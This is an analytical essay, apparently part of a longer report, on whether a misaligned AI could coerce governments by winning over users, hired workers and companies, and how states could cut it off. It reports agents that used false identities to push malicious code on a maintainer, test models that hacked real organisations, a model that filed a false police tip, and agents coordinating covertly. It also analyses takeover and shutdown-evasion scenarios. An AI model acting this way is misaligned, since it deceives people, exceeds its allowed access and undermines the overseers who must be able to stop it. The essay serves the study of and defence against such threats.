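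AI systems can already change people's opinions in a short conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts and claims. Using information about the person added less than one percentage point, which gives little support to the common fear of an AI that knows exactly how to persuade each individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

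*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments comparing AI with skilled persuaders who had money to win: debating champions, professional fundraisers and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. In 18,978 conversations, AI beat every group. It moved opinions 4.6 points further than the elite debaters, who had spent about eight hours researching the issues. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did only as well as debaters who had trained against it. This suggests that much of its advantage comes from how many claims it can make.

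Getting people to act is a different problem from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses after an AI had tried to persuade them, and compared them with people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral. The approaches that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

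| What the AI tried to get | Effect just after the conversation | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a policy | +12.9 points | +1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| A signature on a real petition | +12.8 and +19.7 points in two experiments | – |
| A share of a £1 bonus for charity | +21.3 points | No detectable effect on a new donation after about 4.5 months |
| Lasting help against one's own state | Not tested | Not tested |

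The first and third rows come from the contest with experts, and the second from the petition experiments. All of these requests were legal and asked little of people. The participants had also agreed to talk and were paid for it, whereas an AI looking for helpers would first have to get people's attention. Giving a charity 20 pence more after ten minutes is very weak evidence of whether someone would risk prison for months.

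But the averages may also make recruitment look harder than it is, because an AI would not need to persuade the average person. If it talked to a million people and one in 100,000 helped it for months, it would have ten helpers, and none of these experiments could have detected such a small share. Ten people might achieve nothing, but they might achieve a great deal if one of them ran a data centre. The petition results suggest that most of them would already sympathise with the cause. Since the effects of a single conversation fade, the AI would probably have to keep talking to them.

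### Users who fought for a model

Some people already talk to an AI every day, and a few have campaigned to save one. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users when it launched GPT-5. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts made by 381 accounts in the following days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something like one, and 13% described depending on it for work. In posts complaining that they had lost the right to choose, users also turned private grief into a demand for users' rights. OpenAI brought the model back within days.

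In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. On 10 February, the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) announced a campaign against the decision. OpenAI retired the model despite the campaign and a petition that, according to razomua.media's *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o*, collected more than 22,000 signatures.

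Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts about the campaign from 6,270 accounts, written in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 29% mentioned users' rights. Only about 2% of all the interpretable posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. (Wu used a related model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts.)

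Thousands of people kept up an unpaid campaign for months, which is the closest example of lasting help in the evidence. A researcher quoted in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) warned that a model designed to be emotionally responsive can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety problem. If governments tried to shut down a misaligned AI with millions of devoted users, some of those users might protest, go to court or vote against the politicians responsible.

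All of that would be legal, and much of it would be reasonable for people who had seen no evidence of danger. The campaigners were arguing with a company about a product that had threatened nobody, and nobody has shown that GPT-4o set out to recruit them. We don't know how many would have stayed loyal if it had attacked a power grid. A government could needlessly lose the support of some such users by mocking their attachment or refusing to explain why the AI had to go. It might keep more of them on its side by publishing its evidence and offering a replacement they liked.

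### Hiring strangers

An AI could also pay people who feel no attachment to it. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, advertises itself as a place where AI agents can hire people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 task listings there on 20 February. Ninety-nine were posted through channels meant for software, though people can use those channels too. The median pay was $25 per worker. The site labelled nearly every employer as human, including those behind the 99 listings, so workers could not reliably tell who was hiring them.

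By 31 May agents still seemed to be a small part of the market. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 779 listings, of which 676 had a human label and 72 had an agent or bot label. Those 72 were posted under only 20 names. Almost half of the 779 listings were for tasks in the physical world, such as going to a place, but 404 of the 779 had already been cancelled. Two rival sites had a combined total of one listing.

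RentAHuman said that 539,000 people had registered within two weeks of its launch, and Mehta and Deshkumar counted almost 51,000 applications for the 303 listings. An AI with money could probably pay people to do many small errands, and it might also deceive them.

Errands are of limited use for coercing a state. A stranger who takes a photograph for $25 has no access to a power station and no reason to keep quiet if the police ask about the job. A government could also easily regulate websites of this kind, by requiring them to tell workers when the employer is an AI and to screen what they publish. The site had no such screening, but when Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple screening rules on its listings, the rules flagged 52 of them with one false alarm.

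### The agent and the maintainer

In July 2026 an AI tried to deceive a real person into helping it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the incident in its *Incident Report* (2026), published in August. AISI gave AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

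In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a public software project. The project's maintainers decide which changes to accept. The agent created false identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to complete its task, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions had led agents to believe they could not do so within the rules. The test did not resemble ordinary use, because the institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The institute could not say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

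Reuters (2026) later identified the person who raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who did not help run the project. When he posted a warning, two accounts, both belonging to the agent, assured everyone that the code was safe. Demir told Reuters that their arguments "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot, which confirmed his suspicion, and the project's creator rejected the change.

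The agent asked for one small favour, and approving the code would not have hurt the maintainer at the time. The attempt still failed, because a stranger looked closely and the maintainer heeded his warning. But this was one attempt, and the institute warns that several of the cases could easily have gone the other way, and that human vigilance made the difference. An AI could make thousands of such attempts and would need only some of them to work. Demir also relied on a chatbot from the company that had made the agent's model. If both systems had shared the same hidden goal, he might have withdrawn his warning.

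### How many people would an AI need?

The more people an AI needs, the more likely it is that one of them will refuse or expose it. Suppose each helper has a 1% chance of exposing the operation, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is then about 61% with 50 helpers, 37% with 100, and less than 1% with 500. The 1% is invented, and real helpers influence each other, as Norway's teachers did. Deceived helpers are less likely to expose anything, because they don't know there is anything to expose. But a plan that needs hundreds of knowing helpers is unlikely to stay secret for long.

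An AI that has openly made its demand may not need secrecy, but workers can still hinder it by refusing to work. The occupiers of the Ruhr had soldiers and didn't depend on secrecy, yet they struggled for months to get coal moved when workers refused to cooperate. An AI that needed technicians to keep its machines running would be similarly vulnerable if they stayed at home. To sustain the refusal, their government would have to pay their wages and protect them, perhaps for a long time.

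*AI-Enabled Coups* challenges the assumption that so many people would be needed. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators have always relied on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. Sufficiently advanced AI could do all of this work and obey one person. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their force, because the ruler could replace the strikers. The ruler could also discard even loyal supporters. Even without AI, coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from intervening.

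Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a coup or a power-seeking AI. They argue that economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If companies and ministries replace their staff because machines are cheaper, people lose the influence that came from being needed. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI profits would have less reason to take its citizens' views into account.

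If this is right, automated systems could replace the clerk who might have leaked a document or the engineer who might have refused an order before any AI makes a demand. An AI would then need access to those systems instead of having to recruit people for those jobs.

How much this weakens the argument from refusal depends on which jobs machines can do. Davidson and colleagues assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. They describe this as far beyond what existed in April 2025. AI has advanced quickly since then, especially at work done on computers, but people still do most of the physical work that keeps data centres and power stations running. An AI that made its demands today could probably do its own planning, writing and hacking, but it would still need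 people with physical access to the machines. There are few enough of these people that a government could identify and protect them in advance.

AI systems that replace people can also refuse to cooperate. Claude helped Demir confirm that the code was malicious. But in the institute's tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A coercing AI would then have to win over or break into several systems, any of which might report it.

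## Companies that supply, host or pay a coercing AI

An AI that depends on people depends mainly on companies, because they run the chip factories, most of the networks and many of the power stations. A technician can let the AI into one data centre, but the company that owns the data centre can rent it thousands of computers and keep them running for years, or switch them off.

Companies weigh whether to deal with a coercing AI differently from individuals, because their managers answer to owners who expect a profit and to courts that can fine the company or send its managers to prison. A company is easier to punish than a stranger who runs errands for the AI, but a customer it turns away may go to a competitor.

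### Knowing, not asking and giving in

A company helps a coercing AI knowingly if its managers understand whom they are dealing with and continue because the business is profitable. It might instead make money from a customer it has deliberately avoided investigating. Or it might want to refuse but give in because the AI has threatened to destroy its data or stop its factories.

A company that gives in to a coercer can end up knowingly helping it. In 2013 and 2014 the French cement maker Lafarge paid armed groups in Syria, including Islamic State, about $6 million to keep a factory running. It first paid for safe passage, but later shared revenue with Islamic State and asked the group to hold back competitors' imported cement. Lafarge pleaded guilty in an American court in 2022 and agreed to pay about $778 million.

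It is harder to deter companies from neglecting to check their customers. Suppose a new customer would bring a cloud company a profit of 10, but there is a 5% chance that the customer is a front for an AI. A proper check costs 1, and the company would have to drop the customer if the check found an AI, so checking costs 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 on average. If the company doesn't check, there is a 20% chance that someone else will later expose a customer that is a front, so the company has a 1% chance of being penalized. The penalty would have to be more than 150, or 15 times the profit, for checking to be worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a modest fine would achieve little when exposure is unlikely.

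Under American sanctions law, the Treasury can penalise a company that pays a ransom to a sanctioned group even if the company did not know who was receiving the money. This rule works best when companies have a list of names to check, and an AI renting computers through a newly invented company would not be on one.

### Ransomware

Criminals already coerce companies with ransomware, software that locks or steals data so that they can demand money for returning it or keeping it secret. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) gives the official American figures, based on reports by banks and other financial firms. Reported payments reached a record of about $1.1 billion in 2023, from 1,512 incidents. In 2024 payments fell to about $734 million, although there were almost as many incidents (1,476). The figures include some attempted payments and exclude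 unreported attacks.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, uses a different method and estimates that ransomware payments totaled around $820 million in 2025, falling for the second year in a row. Fewer than 30% of victims paid, the lowest rate the company has recorded, according to Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026).

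That is close to the success rate of the threats between states that Sechser and Fuhrmann counted. But a gang can make money at that rate because each attempt costs little and it can try thousands of victims. It also asks each victim for relatively little. The median payment in 2024 was about $155,000, which may be far less than a hospital would lose in a week without its records. In the terms used earlier, D is small compared with H. The harm has also already begun, and the victim usually has to decide before anyone can help.

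The gangs' threats are weaker when victims doubt that paying will end the harm. FinCEN notes that some attackers asked for more after the first payment. In 2024 Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, paid $22 million to the gang ALPHV. The gang's leaders kept the money, the hacker who had broken in still held the data, and a second group demanded another payment. Each case like this raises *a*, the chance of suffering the harm even after complying, and gives the next victim a reason to refuse.

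### Why paying is good for one firm and bad for all

If a firm would lose 10 by refusing to pay a ransom and can get its data back for 4, paying saves it 6. If the criminals then spend the ransom on attacks that cost other firms 9, the payment leaves firms as a whole 3 worse off. All the firms might therefore sensibly vote for a ban on paying, even though each would still want to pay when it was attacked.

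A ban on ransom payments helps only if it makes attacks unprofitable. If an attack costs the gang 1 and the usual ransom is 4, the gang makes money as long as more than 25% of victims pay. A worldwide payment rate of 30% is only slightly above that, so a ban that covered most victims could make attacks unprofitable. A ban in one country would leave them profitable. If 5% of the world's victims were British and none of them paid again, the rate would fall only to 28.5%.

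British experts made much the same objection to their government's plan. At a workshop by the think tank RUSI in early 2025, some of the 38 participants doubted that a ban would reduce attacks much, because most attackers are opportunists who don't target Britain specifically, and British victims are probably less than 10% of the total.

On 3 December 2026 the UK government announced that it would go ahead with a ban on ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*. The ban is not yet law, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the announcement gave no timetable. Other private companies could still pay. Medium and large ones would have to report an attack within 72 hours, according to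 Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*.

Older bans have a poor record. North Carolina barred its public bodies from paying ransoms in 2021 and Florida did the same in 2022, but criminals still attack them. The bans also do not cover these bodies' suppliers. After hackers stole pupils' records from the school software company PowerSchool in December 2024, the company paid them to delete the data. Five months later, someone used the same data to demand money from schools, including some in North Carolina.

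In 2023 about 40 governments in the International Counter Ransomware Initiative, a group led by the United States, also declared that institutions under their national authority should not pay ransoms. The pledge has no penalties and does not cover companies, and nobody has shown that it reduced attacks. Payments have fallen since, but mostly among victims who remained free to pay, so better backups, distrust of the gangs and police work are more likely causes than the pledge. The American figures fell after the authorities disrupted ALPHV in December 2023 and another large gang, LockBit, two months later.

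An AI would be harder to discourage in this way. If each attack cost it 0.1 instead of 1, it would profit as long as more than 2.5% of victims paid, and few bans could push the rate that low. It might also ask for computing time rather than money, which a law about ransom payments might not cover. And it might need only one cloud company to give in, rather than the steady income a gang needs.

### Companies that profit when others refuse

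In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), a study of American sanctions since 1950, the political scientist Bryan Early finds that sanctions are much less likely to work when third countries help the target. Some do so for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did when it subsidised Cuba. Others do so for profit, and in these cases private firms largely make the decisions, trading where it is profitable while their governments ignore it.

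He found that America's own allies and partners were often among the countries that most undermined American embargoes. They already traded heavily with the target and could expect Washington to forgive them. The United Arab Emirates, for example, relied on American military protection while traders in Dubai sold Iran goods it could not buy directly.

When some firms refuse to supply a coercing AI, the others can profit more by selling to it. If ten cloud companies compete for the AI's business, the winner may earn little profit. If nine refuse, the tenth can charge far more. An agreement among most suppliers to refuse could therefore make the last one harder to persuade, unless the penalty for selling rises with the price.

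However, sanctions often hurt their target without stopping its trade. After 2022 Russia kept getting Western electronics through firms in countries such as Turkey and Kyrgyzstan, but it paid more and waited longer. An AI in the same position would get less computing power for its money, which might delay it by months. But it could need much less than a country at war, so a leaky embargo might let through enough.

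### What AI companies disclosed in 2026

A company can refuse to supply a dangerous AI only if it knows the AI exists, and it may have to learn this from a competitor. The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how quickly AI companies share bad news, although none of them involved a company helping an AI to coerce anyone.

Irregular, a security company, tests AI models for their developers by having the models hack simulated networks. Some of its tests in the spring were mistakenly connected to the internet, although developers had told the models they were offline. Models from four companies then broke into real organisations. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

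| Company | When it found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 23–24 July, from its own records | 30 July |
| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | Late July | August |
| Google | Late July | 18 September, after a newspaper report |

Irregular later confirmed that all four labs had been describing the same issue. Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that until then, the public had heard of what looked like separate failures. Irregular timed its own account to follow its customers' statements, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Google had seen no need for an announcement because it believed its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

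Warnings between the companies travelled much faster, reaching the others within a week. Anthropic started looking for similar incidents because OpenAI had just disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company searched 141,006 test runs and told Irregular and the victims on 27 July. Two days later Irregular told OpenAI about its own case, and OpenAI (2026) adds that Irregular also reported related incidents at other laboratories.

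So telling outsiders was the slow part, and in a real emergency those outsiders would include the governments that had to act. The first public account may also understate the problem. In July Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. In its fuller assessment on 9 September, it found that its models had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to do harm in pursuit of a task. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that, but for six weeks outsiders had only the milder account.

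In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic failed for more than two months to notice that its model had sent the police a false tip. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had set to perform example tasks on random web pages, filled in a police form and claimed to remember seeing someone near the scene of an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police said the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip was unacceptable.

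Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of those 81 days, and it told the police nine days after finding it. A duty to report quickly would have shortened only those nine days. Anthropic had spent part of July searching its cybersecurity tests, but the tip was sent during an ordinary task that nobody seems to have been watching closely. Nothing suggests that the company avoided looking, but a company gains little by searching for embarrassing behaviour that no one else has noticed. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins either.

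These harms were small, and the models made no effort to stay hidden for long. Once the companies had stopped the tests, waiting to tell the public put nobody in further danger. A company whose AI was threatening a government would face far more pressure to speak, but would also have far more to lose by admitting that the AI was its own.

### Could a few companies cut it off?

The case for a joint cut-off is that some parts of the supply chain have almost no competition. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than half of the cloud computing market. The Dubai firms that Early describes could buy ordinary goods from many countries, but nobody can build a rival to TSMC during a crisis.

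Although chip makers have the fewest competitors, their refusal would take the longest to have any effect. Cloud companies could act much faster, but there are many smaller ones besides the big three. If each provider has a 95% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them refuse is about 86% with three providers and 8% with fifty.

Which side is right therefore depends on how much computing power the AI needs. An AI that needs a large share of the world's advanced chips has to deal with a handful of companies, and competition among small providers won't help it. If a few thousand chips are enough, it needs only one careless or frightened provider. Better software lets the same model run on fewer chips, so the AI's position is likely to improve over time.

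Companies also do not always cover for their competitors, or even for their partners. In June 2026 Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main cloud suppliers, made a report that raised the US government's concern about Anthropic's newest models. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's side claimed that Anthropic at first dismissed the problem. This is one anonymous account from a party to the dispute, but the episode suggests that a host may be willing to report a valuable customer.

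According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories are privately working through scenarios in which a runaway AI attacks power, water or banking. To cut off such an AI, they would also need to plan with cloud and power companies. Rivals that agree to refuse a customer may break competition law, so they would want a government order or an exemption first.

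### What governments can order

The US government has already forced a company to switch off its best models, though not because they were out of control. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order, issued under export-control rules, barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To ensure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The department soon lifted the restrictions.

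This shows that a developer can quickly withdraw a model if the developer cooperates and runs the model itself. An export rule can stop customers from using a model, but it may not stop the model from running on the developer's own machines, and it doesn't stop a stolen copy from running.

Cutting the electricity would be harder. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it quickly. If the companies did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. They would also have to find the machines, and backup generators and batteries might keep those running. In two recent events, data centres that had lost their grid connection kept running on their own power.

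In July two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act to give the government clearer powers. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow, restrict or shut down their models, and the secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists possible triggers, including an AI sabotaging a shutdown instruction and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A company could ask for a review, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, according to CNews' *В США обяжут разработчиков устанавливать на ИИ-модели «стоп-кран»* (2026).

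The bill covers companies that operate a very large model, offer it to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. That would include the main American laboratories, but probably not a small cloud company unknowingly hosting a copy, which is the supplier a fleeing AI would be most likely to use. Another concern, which Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, raised in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), is that companies might meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety.

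In October the bill was still pending, and it could be months before any such law reached the president, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed similar powers in November, along with shutdown plans that developers would write with their cloud providers. The state acknowledges in its own report that disabling models already running on independent servers would be difficult, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but the Act's procedures are better suited to unsafe products than to emergencies.

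A company may also disobey an order because the AI is threatening it. Under the American bill, a company that defied an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. If it believed the AI would destroy $1 billion of its property for obeying, it could defy the order for 50 days before even the maximum fines matched that loss. Larger fines would give it more reason to obey, but they would punish a victim. A government could instead promise in advance to cover the losses of any company that obeyed, which would remove most of the company's reason to give in to the AI.
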